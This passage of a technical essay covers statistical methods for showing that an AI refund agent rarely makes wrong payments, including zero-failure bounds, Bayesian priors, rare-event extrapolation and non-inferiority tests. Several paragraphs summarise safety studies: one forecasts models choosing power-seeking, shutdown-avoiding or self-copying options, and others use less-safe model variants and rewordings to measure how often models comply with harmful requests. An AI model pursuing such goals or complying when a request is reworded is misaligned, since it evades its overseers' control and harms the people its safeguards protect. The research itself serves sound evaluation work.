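The retailer has to choose the number of allowed failures before the test. Suppose it plans for 30,000 clean runs, sees one wrong payment, and extends the test to 47,400 runs with one allowed. An agent at the limit now has two chances to pass, so it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the retailer would also extend to 63,000 runs after a second failure, that rises to 9.4%. *CORE-RL* suggests adding runs only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves money, but the exact bound assumes a fixed number of runs, so it doesn't account for the extra chances.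 Stopping early to reject an agent doesn't raise its chance of passing, so a retailer that allows two wrong payments can end the test at the third.

### Fixing a failure and testing again

Suppose the candidate issues its first wrong refund on run 20,000. The team rewrites part of the prompt, confirms that the failed session now succeeds, and completes the last 10,000 runs without another. Only those last 10,000 runs count toward the new agent's bound, because the first 20,000 tested the agent before its prompt changed. With 10,000 clean runs, the team can support an upper bound of only 3 in 10,000, or 60 wrong refunds a month.

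The old count would carry over if the team knew that the fix had removed one fault and changed nothing else. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it can make a program. They think the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from it. The case for restarting the count is stronger for an agent, because a new sentence in the prompt can affect its behaviour on every request.

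The new version also needs a fresh sample of sessions for its bound, rather than a rerun of the same 30,000. If the agent confuses two accounts in one of every ten runs of the failed session, it will pass a single rerun of that session 90% of the time even if the fix did nothing. The old set is also easier than fresh traffic, because the old version handled the other 29,999 sessions correctly and the team wrote its fix to correct the failed one. The old sessions are still useful for catching known faults that return.

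Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a version will pass by chance. If the retailer puts ten successive versions through the zero-failure test, and each has a rate of harmful actions exactly at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A version that passes after nine earlier ones have failed therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes at the first attempt.

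Repairs also bring diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, and the remaining ones take longer to find and improve reliability less when removed. In Littlewood and Strigini's data for a command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th, less than a fourfold increase. By then, the system's total running time was almost 12 times what it had been at the 40th failure.

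### Bayesian bounds

The 95% in the confidence bound is how often the test would reject an agent whose failure rate was exactly at the limit. It isn't the probability that the candidate meets the limit. To get that probability, the retailer must first state what it believes about the failure rate, then use Bayes' theorem to update that belief with the results.

Analysts usually express such a belief as a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. After k failures in n runs, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so a works like a count of earlier failures and b like a count of earlier successes. With a = b = 1, every failure rate is equally likely at the start. After n clean runs, the probability that the true rate is above p is then:

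(1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹

This is almost the same formula as before, and the retailer again needs about 30,000 clean runs to be 95% sure.

Other priors meant to express ignorance give different answers. With a = b = 0.5, another common choice, about 19,200 clean runs are enough. As a and b approach zero, the method breaks down because a test without failures no longer yields a proper probability distribution. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts and recommends a candid prior that uses all the available information. It adds that a deliberately cautious bound may backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation.

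*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly criticizes the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when analysts combine several bounds. Suppose the retailer checks its 30,000 runs for ten kinds of harmful action and finds none. The rule gives a bound of 1 in 10,000 for each kind, and adding the ten bounds gives 10 in 10,000. But since none of the ten kinds occurred in any run, the same runs support a bound of 1 in 10,000 for all ten together.

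The Bayesian calculation can also predict the chance that the agent will keep running without failure, which may be easier for a manager to use than a bound. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no particular belief about a system and then sees it run for some time without failure, they should give it an even chance of running that long again. After 30,000 clean test runs, the refund agent has about a 50% chance of getting through the next 30,000 live sessions, or four and a half days of traffic, without a wrong payment. Its chance of getting through a whole month without one is about 13%.

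### What the incumbent's record can add

The retailer usually knows more than this, because the incumbent has a record. Suppose it has handled 1 million sessions in five months and made 20 wrong payments, a rate one fifth of the limit. Using these counts as the prior for the candidate can hide a serious problem. A candidate with a rate ten times the limit would make about 30 wrong payments in 30,000 test runs. Pooling those runs with the incumbent's record gives 50 wrong payments in 1,030,000 sessions, or about half the limit, so the retailer would release the candidate.

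The incumbent's million sessions are evidence about the candidate only if the update did not change the failure rate, which is in doubt. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) finds the same problem in hardware predictions that rely on old data. New data would eventually correct the estimate, but engineers never have enough of it. The paper recommends using expert judgement to model the change that the new design is likely to make.

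Conservative Bayesian inference can bound the probability of a rare harmful action without requiring the assessor to specify a full prior. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, updates every prior consistent with them, and reports the worst result.

Suppose the retailer is 90% sure that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, and has no view about how bad it is otherwise. The worst prior for a clean test puts 90% of the probability at the incumbent's rate, r, and the other 10% just above the limit, L, where a clean test is hardest to tell from a safe agent's. After n clean runs, the odds that the candidate meets its limit are at least:

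(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × [(1 − r) ÷ (1 − L)]ⁿ

With r at 0.2 in 10,000 and L at 1 in 10,000, about 9,300 clean runs are enough to make the retailer 95% sure, at a cost of $4,700 instead of $15,000. But if the retailer is only 50% sure at the start, it needs about 36,800 runs, more than the standard test requires. If it specifies only that the candidate is 90% likely to be within the limit, without saying how far within, no number of clean runs raises the worst-case figure above 90%.

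So almost everything depends on whether the 90% is justified, and past updates are one source of evidence. If n earlier updates all succeeded, and the assessor began with no view about the success rate, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Littlewood and Strigini apply this formula to software development methods. Eight successful updates give 90%, and 99% would take 98. However, the formula treats every update as the same kind of trial, and eight successful changes of wording are little evidence that a new model is safe. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

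A team can use the incumbent's record to find which requests lead to wrong payments and how often they arrive, but not to rule out new kinds of failure in an update. Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that an observer who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can give it an even chance of running for 1 million hours only if they thought that chance almost as high before the test.

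How sure the retailer should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In Kaur's version, a company compares the harm of releasing an unsafe system with the harm of an unnecessary delay. Suppose it counts the first as 100 times worse and initially considers the rate of harmful actions equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or half that. It then needs 92,097 clean trials before release is the better choice. For the refund agent, those trials would cost about $46,000.

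### The argument from aircraft and cars

Engineers who build safety-critical systems faced this problem decades before AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that nobody could show by testing that complex software meets civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, since a billion hours without failure would give only an even chance that the next billion would also be free of failure. Other evidence, such as good development methods, the record of similar products and mathematical proofs, each adds some confidence. But they judged that even all of it together would fall several orders of magnitude short of the confidence some systems need.

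NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see a single failure in a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. The expected time is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. They also tried to shorten the wait with models that extrapolate from the failure rates seen as programmers remove bugs. For six experimental programs, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

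Redundancy did not solve the problem either, because separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Engineers can multiply two modest failure rates to get a tiny one only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on 1 million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, probably in part because some inputs are hard for everyone. For the same reason, a retailer that has a second model approve the refund agent's payments can't simply multiply the two models' error rates.

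Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. They are also unlikely to drive that far without a death. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, over about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release.

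### Replies to the argument

Some replies to the RAND report change what the test counts. Bishop (2016), in a mailing-list response titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and air bags will still keep most crashes from killing anyone, and about 1 million miles are enough to compare crash rates. Kalra and Paddock's table in the RAND report gives 1.6 million for reported crashes, so the two sides agree on the arithmetic. The weak point of Bishop's proposal is its assumption that self-driving cars' crashes are no deadlier than human drivers' crashes.

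*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine road testing with prior evidence. The method can reduce the mileage needed when the car's design gives strong reasons to expect safety, but someone must still justify those reasons. The 1993 papers reached the same conclusion, so the reply makes their argument more precise without overturning it.

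Looking back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain that the lowest failure probability anyone can support depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. They had not set a permanent limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, as readers commonly assumed, and faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible. They add that in very long tests, the main doubt is no longer about the number of runs but about whether the test equipment and the check on each result are right. For example, if the retailer's simulated payment service refuses any transfer to an unfamiliar account, the refund agent will make no wrong payments whether the test has 30,000 runs or 30 million.

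Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that can be tested much faster than they operate. A system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, but the refund agent comes close. The retailer can run many copies at once, so if a run takes three minutes and 100 go in parallel, 30,000 runs take 15 hours. The retailer's limit is also far less strict than the aviation one. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of 1 in a billion would take about 3 billion clean runs.

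There is no agreement about what to do when testing would take too many runs to be practical. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, aviation guidance does not rely on methods for predicting software reliability, on the grounds that their results do not deserve confidence. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the most critical systems, but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini object to using this difficulty as an excuse for certifying software on good practice alone. They prefer to state the low confidence openly, or to design the surrounding system so that the software does not have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s took the second approach by never assuming a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software,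 which is also the refund agent's limit.

The remaining reply is that releasing the system would supply the missing evidence. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, notes that 10,000 cars would drive as far in six weeks as 100 cars would in more than 12 years, and that standards could be so strict that the cars never reach the road. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* adds that the cars improve as they drive more miles. Bishop and other researchers have called the gradual version "confidence bootstrapping". *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that they consider it inevitable and offer a conservative Bayesian method to limit the risk at each step. For the retailer, live traffic would supply 30,000 sessions in four and a half days at no testing cost.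 But if the candidate's true rate were ten times the limit, about 30 of those sessions would send a real customer's money to the wrong account.

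## Estimating harms too rare to appear in testing

Ruling out a rare harm with a test that shows no failures takes many runs, partly because the test records only whether each run failed. A run in which the refund agent nearly paid the wrong account counts the same as one in which that mistake was never likely. Researchers have tried two ways to learn more from each run. One is to measure how close each test input comes to causing a failure, then extrapolate to larger numbers of inputs. The other is to test mostly on the kinds of input where failures are common, then correct the estimate for that choice.

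### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, took the first approach at Anthropic. They start from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that the model's response to it shows a given harmful behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 will usually look as safe in a test as one with a probability of 1 in a billion, but it is much closer to causing harm. The method has four steps:

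1. Draw a set of m evaluation queries from the same population as the live ones, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that only 1 query in n exceeds, which is −(log n + b) / a, and turn it back into a probability.

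For example, suppose 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and 1 query in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6 and −4, so the tenfold increase in queries multiplied the exponent by two-thirds. On the fitted line, every further tenfold increase does the same, so the forecast is about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

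The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions these follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, for which log S approaches a straight line at high scores. They use the line to forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
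- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can differ widely. If each of the refund agent's 200,000 monthly sessions had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a wrong payment, the worst-query risk would be only 1 in 100,000 and the behaviour frequency would be zero at any sensible threshold. But the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one wrong payment in a month, would be 86%.

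### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split the queries into small evaluation sets and large deployment sets so they could check each forecast. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024 and now several generations old, and their base models.

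Extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 produced misuse forecasts within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. In the main worst-query tests, which used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. For behaviour frequency, the line's average error was about a factor of 6, compared with more than 4,000 for the baseline.

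Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked the model two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The worst-query forecasts had an average error of about 15%, compared with about 32% for the baseline. When no prompt in the evaluation set made the misaligned answer more likely than the other, the error rose to about 55%, compared with 90% for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well on scores that combined ten questions. Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

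Later tests are less encouraging. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. It forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. At each model's worst deployment size, the true figure was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These forecasts used only 44 evaluation prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used. With 5,000 prompts and other measures of risk, the forecasts were more often too high.

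Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three sources. The ten highest scores are partly luck, which usually pushes the forecast up. The true curve may also bend away from the line, in either direction. The third and most dangerous source is that the evaluation set may lack a rare kind of input that occurs in use. For example, if a sample of refund sessions contains no gift orders, the scores from ordinary sessions provide no information about gift orders, so fitting the line better would not help.

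Schwarzer and Niekum solve this by fine-tuning the model until its highest scores follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a small model had to protect a password. But the method requires access to the model's weights and training examples of the rare inputs.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They estimated the risk of 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries and used the estimates to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70% with good accuracy. However, the set consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random, so almost every query in the larger part had other wordings of the same request in the smaller part. A retailer can't count on its test queries matching customers' requests this closely when customers bring new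 kinds of request.

### Why agents are harder

In most of their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues defined the harmful response as one fixed sentence. They could therefore multiply the model's token probabilities to get the sentence's probability without sampling any responses.

An agent can make the same wrong payment after very many different sequences of messages and tool calls. For example, it may search for an order, open a customer's record, ask a question and then call the payment tool. Each sequence depends on tool results that the model doesn't generate. The retailer can't list every sequence and add up their probabilities, so it has to run each session many times and count the wrong payments.

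Running 1,000 sessions 100 times each would cost $50,000, more than three times as much as the 30,000 clean runs. An agent exactly at the limit would make about ten wrong payments in those 100,000 runs, probably concentrated in a few sessions. The method needs ten sessions with at least one wrong payment each, and it would often find fewer.

Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 to 500 responses to each query. When no evaluation query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a deployment query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. They suggest saving money by dropping a query as soon as it is clearly not among the riskiest. But their queries were deliberate attempts to extract dangerous information, so harmful responses were much more common than wrong payments would be in ordinary refund sessions.

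If the model's provider reveals token probabilities, the retailer could also pause each run just before the payment and read the probability the model gives to any wrong account number. This takes one run per session, but it would miss mistakes from earlier in the run. For example, an agent that has already opened the wrong customer's record may give the wrong number a probability close to 1.

### Stratified sampling

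If the retailer already knows which sessions are risky, it can use stratified sampling. It divides sessions into groups, tests each group separately and weights the results by each group's share of live traffic.

The most efficient way to divide the runs, known as Neyman allocation, makes the number of runs in each group proportional to

WₕSₕ / √cₕ

where Wₕ is group h's share of live traffic, Sₕ is the standard deviation of its outcomes and cₕ is the cost of a run. Suppose the agent is exactly at its limit, and 2% of sessions, those involving customers with similar accounts, carry 90% of the risk. The failure rate is then 45 in 10,000 in the risky group and about 1 in 100,000 elsewhere. The rule gives the risky group 30% of the runs, and the result is as precise as a plain random sample five times as large. If the retailer has misjudged where the risk lies, it loses precision, but the estimate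 stays unbiased.

*ReLE* (2026) uses this rule to test language models across subject areas, first estimating Sₕ from a pilot sample of each group. That approach would fail for wrong payments, because a pilot of ordinary sessions would almost certainly contain none. The estimate of Sₕ would then be zero, and the rule would assign no more runs to those sessions.

Stratification helps much less with an upper bound. The risky group is allowed 45 wrong payments per 10,000 of its sessions, and about 665 clean runs, costing $333, are enough to support that bound. But the other 98% of sessions must account for no more than a tenth of the overall limit, and bounding their rate that tightly takes about 294,000 clean runs.

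The retailer can avoid those extra runs by bounding only the overall rate, not the rate in each group. The smallest test that can establish this bound with no harms observed draws from the groups in proportion to their traffic, with about 600 runs from the risky group and 29,400 from the rest. This is the same as the original 30,000-run test, so grouping saves no runs.

The retailer can use fewer test runs only if it assumes that the other sessions carry at most a tenth of the risk. The incumbent's record could support this assumption. If 18 of its 20 wrong payments came from the risky group, that group's true share of the risk is probably at least 72%, and even at 72% about 830 clean runs would be enough. But the update could still cause new failures in the other sessions, which the incumbent's record would not show.

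### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the same idea to individual inputs or responses. The tester draws samples from a proposal distribution Q, under which failures are more common, instead of from the real distribution P. Each failure then counts in proportion to how much less likely it was under P:

estimated failure rate = (1 / k) × the sum of P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ) over the failures among k samples

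For example, the retailer could take half of its test runs from the risky 2% of sessions. A wrong payment in a risky session would have a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and one in an ordinary session would have a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. In a test of 10,000 runs, a single wrong payment in an ordinary session would raise the estimate by about 2 in 10,000, twice the limit.

Large weights like this are the method's main weakness. If the proposal rarely produces a kind of failure that matters under P, a test will usually miss it and give an estimate that is too low, but will occasionally catch it and give one that is far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which repeatedly shifts its proposal toward inputs that have led to failures, guards against it by mixing in samples from P. If a tenth of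 the samples come from P, no weight can exceed 10.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran an early test of such methods by estimating how often random inputs would make tiny language models, with one to four layers, choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, which they found with 4.3 billion samples, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 model calls. Two methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that triggered the token, and two others extrapolated from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both were more accurate than plain sampling.

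Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an essay from their employer, the Alignment Research Center, gives the same reason for wanting methods that do not depend on finding one. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), reports that the search often finds no such input for the rarest tokens, so the importance sampling estimate falls to zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Wu and Hilton acknowledged that a single token was an unrealistic target, since the failures people worry about involve long responses or actions in the world.

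### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

Later work studied rare responses rather than rare inputs. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but it complied with 74% of them at least once in the 10,000 samples. To estimate the probability of compliance with fewer samples, they altered the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version and reweighted the results. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

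They also estimated that one harmful request had less than a 1 in a million chance of succeeding with Microsoft's Phi-4, but a rewording with the same meaning succeeded 19% of the time. A refund test that uses only one wording for each problem could miss a similar jump.

Two newer methods use a less safe model and extrapolation. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mixed the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses requests. They measured how often various mixtures complied with harmful requests, fitted a line to the logarithm of the rate, and extended the line to estimate the original model's rate. The method identified which requests the model would ever comply with as well as plain sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer responses.

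Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reverse the change that safety training made to a model's token probabilities, then continue in the same direction past the original model until failures are common. One batch of labelled responses gives both the failure rate at that point and the slope of the line they use to estimate the safety-trained model's rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. About 1,000 labelled responses were enough to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

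Despite this large saving, most retailers could not use the method because it needs the full token probabilities of two versions of the model, which customers of a commercial interface do not normally have. Reichherzer and colleagues also measured short pieces of code written in response to a fixed prompt, whereas a refund agent writes many messages and reacts to tools and customers. Angell and colleagues sketch an extension to conversations that multiplies the weights from each turn, but they did not test it. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% per token in the same direction, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000.

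A less safe model may also fail in different ways from the real agent. If it misdirects refunds because it skips identity checks, while the real agent does so because it confuses customers with the same surname, a low estimate from the less safe model is no evidence that the real agent is safe.

### Splitting runs at dangerous moments

Another family of methods needs no second model. These methods break a rare failure into a chain of more common events and multiply their probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that periodically checks unfinished responses and allocates more of the budget to those that seem likely to end in the failure. It uses the model's internal activations to identify them, so it still requires access to the model.

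*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's responses. The method keeps the prompts that produce the worst responses, varies them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. With as few as 200 queries, it estimated the probability of extremely long responses from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the paper says the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The method also needs a numerical measure of how close a response is to failure. Response length works for overlong responses, but *SCARCE* (2026) points out that violations of a safety policy have no natural measure.

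Testers can estimate the rate of a rare harm by measuring the more common steps that lead to it. Suppose the refund agent opens the wrong customer's record in 1 session in 500, and then pays that customer 1 time in 20, so that 1 session in 10,000 ends in a wrong payment. In 5,000 test runs, the retailer would see the wrong record open about ten times. If its test system can save the state of a run, it can continue each of those ten runs 100 times from the point where the record opens and expect about 50 wrong payments. The whole test would cost at most $3,000, while 30,000 ordinary runs would cost $15,000 and produce only about three wrong payments.

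The estimate would still be rough, because it rests on about ten different sessions. It also covers only wrong payments that begin with the agent opening the wrong record. If the agent opens the right record but copies the account number incorrectly, the retailer can catch the error only in the original 5,000 runs.

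## Testing whether the new version is worse than the old one

A candidate that stays within the limit on wrong payments may still handle ordinary requests worse than the incumbent. Teams often look for such a regression, meaning a real worsening and not chance variation, by running both versions on a test set and checking whether the candidate's score is significantly lower. A small test will usually miss a regression, so teams are wrong to conclude from the lack of a significant drop that the update did no harm.

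Suppose the refund agent's candidate succeeds in 87% of sessions instead of 90%, which would mean 6,000 more failures a month. If the retailer runs each version 100 times and uses a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has only about a 16% chance of detecting the drop. If it ships whenever the test finds no significant difference, it would therefore release this candidate 84% of the time, compared with 20% if it ran each version 1,400 times. Under this rule, running fewer tests makes a worse candidate more likely to be released.

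### Difference tests and non-inferiority tests

The rule relies on a difference test, which starts from the assumption that the two versions are equally good and needs strong evidence to reject it. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the candidate is worse by at least some margin set in advance, and the candidate passes only if the results rule that out. Let d be the candidate's measured success rate minus the incumbent's, s the standard error of d, and Δ the margin. With a 5% one-sided error rate, the two rules are:

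- No significant difference: ship if d + 1.645s ≥ 0.
- Non-inferiority: ship if d − 1.645s ≥ −Δ.

With fewer runs, s is larger, so the first condition becomes easier to meet and the second becomes harder.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated 20,000 release decisions about a candidate that was slightly worse than the allowed margin. With 512 test examples, a rule that blocked the candidate only if the harm was statistically significant released it 93% of the time. A rule that checked whether the measured drop was within the margin, with no allowance for chance, released it 41% of the time. An exact non-inferiority test released it 3% of the time.

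This protection can also block good updates. Zhang and colleagues tried a cautious non-inferiority test on small networks that classify handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 final test examples of each digit. The test blocked every candidate, including some that were slightly more accurate on average than the incumbent.

Researchers also use these tests outside releases. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares AI agents with people at working out what unfamiliar software does. It counts an agent as non-inferior if the results rule out a score more than 1 point below that of the top human group. To claim that removing part of an agent didn't change its performance, it uses two one-sided tests to show that the score moved by less than 1 point in either direction. A release gate can normally ignore the upper limit, since an improvement is no reason to block a candidate.

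### How many runs a comparison takes

If the two versions run on separate random tasks, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / Δ²

p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates of the two versions. For a difference test, Δ is the gap between them. For a non-inferiority test, Δ is the margin, assuming the versions are equally good. A 5% one-sided error rate gives z₁ = 1.645. 80% power gives z₂ = 0.842, and means an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of Δ or, in a non-inferiority test, of showing non-inferiority when the versions are equally good. The costs in the table cover both versions.

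| Purpose of the test | Runs of each version | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fall in success from 90% to 87% | 1,400 | $1,400 |
| Show the candidate is within 3 points, if both succeed 90% of the time | 1,240 | $1,240 |
| Show the candidate is within 1 point, if both succeed 90% of the time | 11,100 | $11,100 |
| Detect a doubling of wrong payments from 1 in 10,000 | 185,000 | $185,000 |

The first two tests cost about the same but differ in which mistake they make less often. The difference test blocks an equally good candidate 5% of the time and ships one that is 3 points worse 20% of the time. For the non-inferiority test, those rates are 20% and 5%. The non-inferiority test is the better choice if 6,000 extra failures a month would hurt the retailer more than a delayed release.

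The number of runs needed also depends on how good the new version really is. Showing that it is no more than 3 points worse than the old one takes about 660 runs of each version if it is actually 1 point better, and about 2,900 of each if it is actually 1 point worse.

The retailer should set the margin by how much extra failure it can accept, not by how much testing it can do. Jarmak recommends designing a test around the smallest change that would alter the decision, and writing that figure down before seeing results. Calculating a test's power afterwards from the measured difference is circular, because a small difference will always make the power look low. After an inconclusive test, the useful figure is the smallest regression that the planned test could reliably have detected.

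Comparing the two versions on wrong payments is hardly practical. Even if the incumbent's live record established its rate exactly, detecting a doubling would take about 90,000 runs of the candidate alone. Testing the candidate against a fixed limit takes only about 30,000 runs without a wrong payment, and is closer to what the retailer wants to know.

### Unpaired and paired tests

When the two versions run on different tasks, Fisher's exact test can compare their failures without a normal approximation. Suppose each version has n runs and there are k failures in total. If the versions are equally good, the chance that exactly x of those failures belong to the candidate is:

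C(n, x) × C(n, k − x) / C(2n, k)

The p-value is the sum of this chance for the observed x and every larger value. It is the probability of a result at least this bad for the candidate if nothing has changed. If the incumbent fails 10 of 100 runs and the candidate fails 17 of 100, the p-value is about 11%, so even a 7-point gap could easily be luck. When failures are rare and both versions have the same number of runs, the calculation is almost like tossing a coin to decide which version each failure came from. If the candidate makes four wrong payments in 30,000 runs and the incumbent makes none in 30,000, the p-value is about 1 in 16. It would take five wrong payments to none to bring it below 5%.

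Running both versions on the same tasks usually gives a more sensitive test. Suppose the retailer runs each version once on the same 1,000 tasks:

| | Incumbent succeeds | Incumbent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate succeeds | 855 | 25 |
| Candidate fails | 45 | 75 |

The incumbent fails 100 tasks and the candidate fails 120. Fisher's test, which would treat these as 2,000 unrelated runs, gives a p-value of about 9%. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 70 tasks on which the versions disagree. If they are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. With b tasks that only the incumbent solves and c that only the candidate solves, the exact one-sided p-value is:

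sum over i from b to b + c of C(b + c, i) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ

For 45 disagreements out of 70 against the candidate, this is about 1%, which is strong evidence of a regression.

Pairing helps because a difficult task tends to be difficult for both versions. If x and y are the versions' outcomes on a task, the variance of the average difference over N tasks is:

[Var(x) + Var(y) − 2Cov(x, y)] / N

The covariance is positive when the versions tend to fail on the same tasks. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.5, pairing halves the variance, and the 3-point non-inferiority test needs about 620 tasks instead of 1,240. But pairing does not remove the variation between runs of the same task, and two versions will usually agree less than two runs of the same version.

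With m runs of each version on every task, the retailer should again average them first, which leaves one difference per task. The variance of the average difference then has two sources:

[V + (W₁ + W₂) / m] / N

V is the variance of the true change across tasks, and W₁ and W₂ are the variances between runs of the same task for each version. If the update changes every task about equally, V is near zero and repeating a task is almost as useful as adding a new one. If the update fixes gift orders but breaks partial refunds, V is large and the retailer needs more tasks.

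A pairing is valid only if both versions receive the same task under the same conditions. Jarmak abandoned a planned comparison of coding agents because one version would have received a modified copy of the software project under the same task name. Both versions also need the same tool permissions, time limits and grader. For the refund agent, the test database must return to its starting state between runs, or the first version's refund may already be recorded when the second version starts.

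### Paired tests on degraded models

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used McNemar's test to compare compressed language models with their originals, question by question. The models had been compressed to run more efficiently, mainly by storing their numbers with fewer bits. The researchers used six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in all, but left out one benchmark for the largest model.

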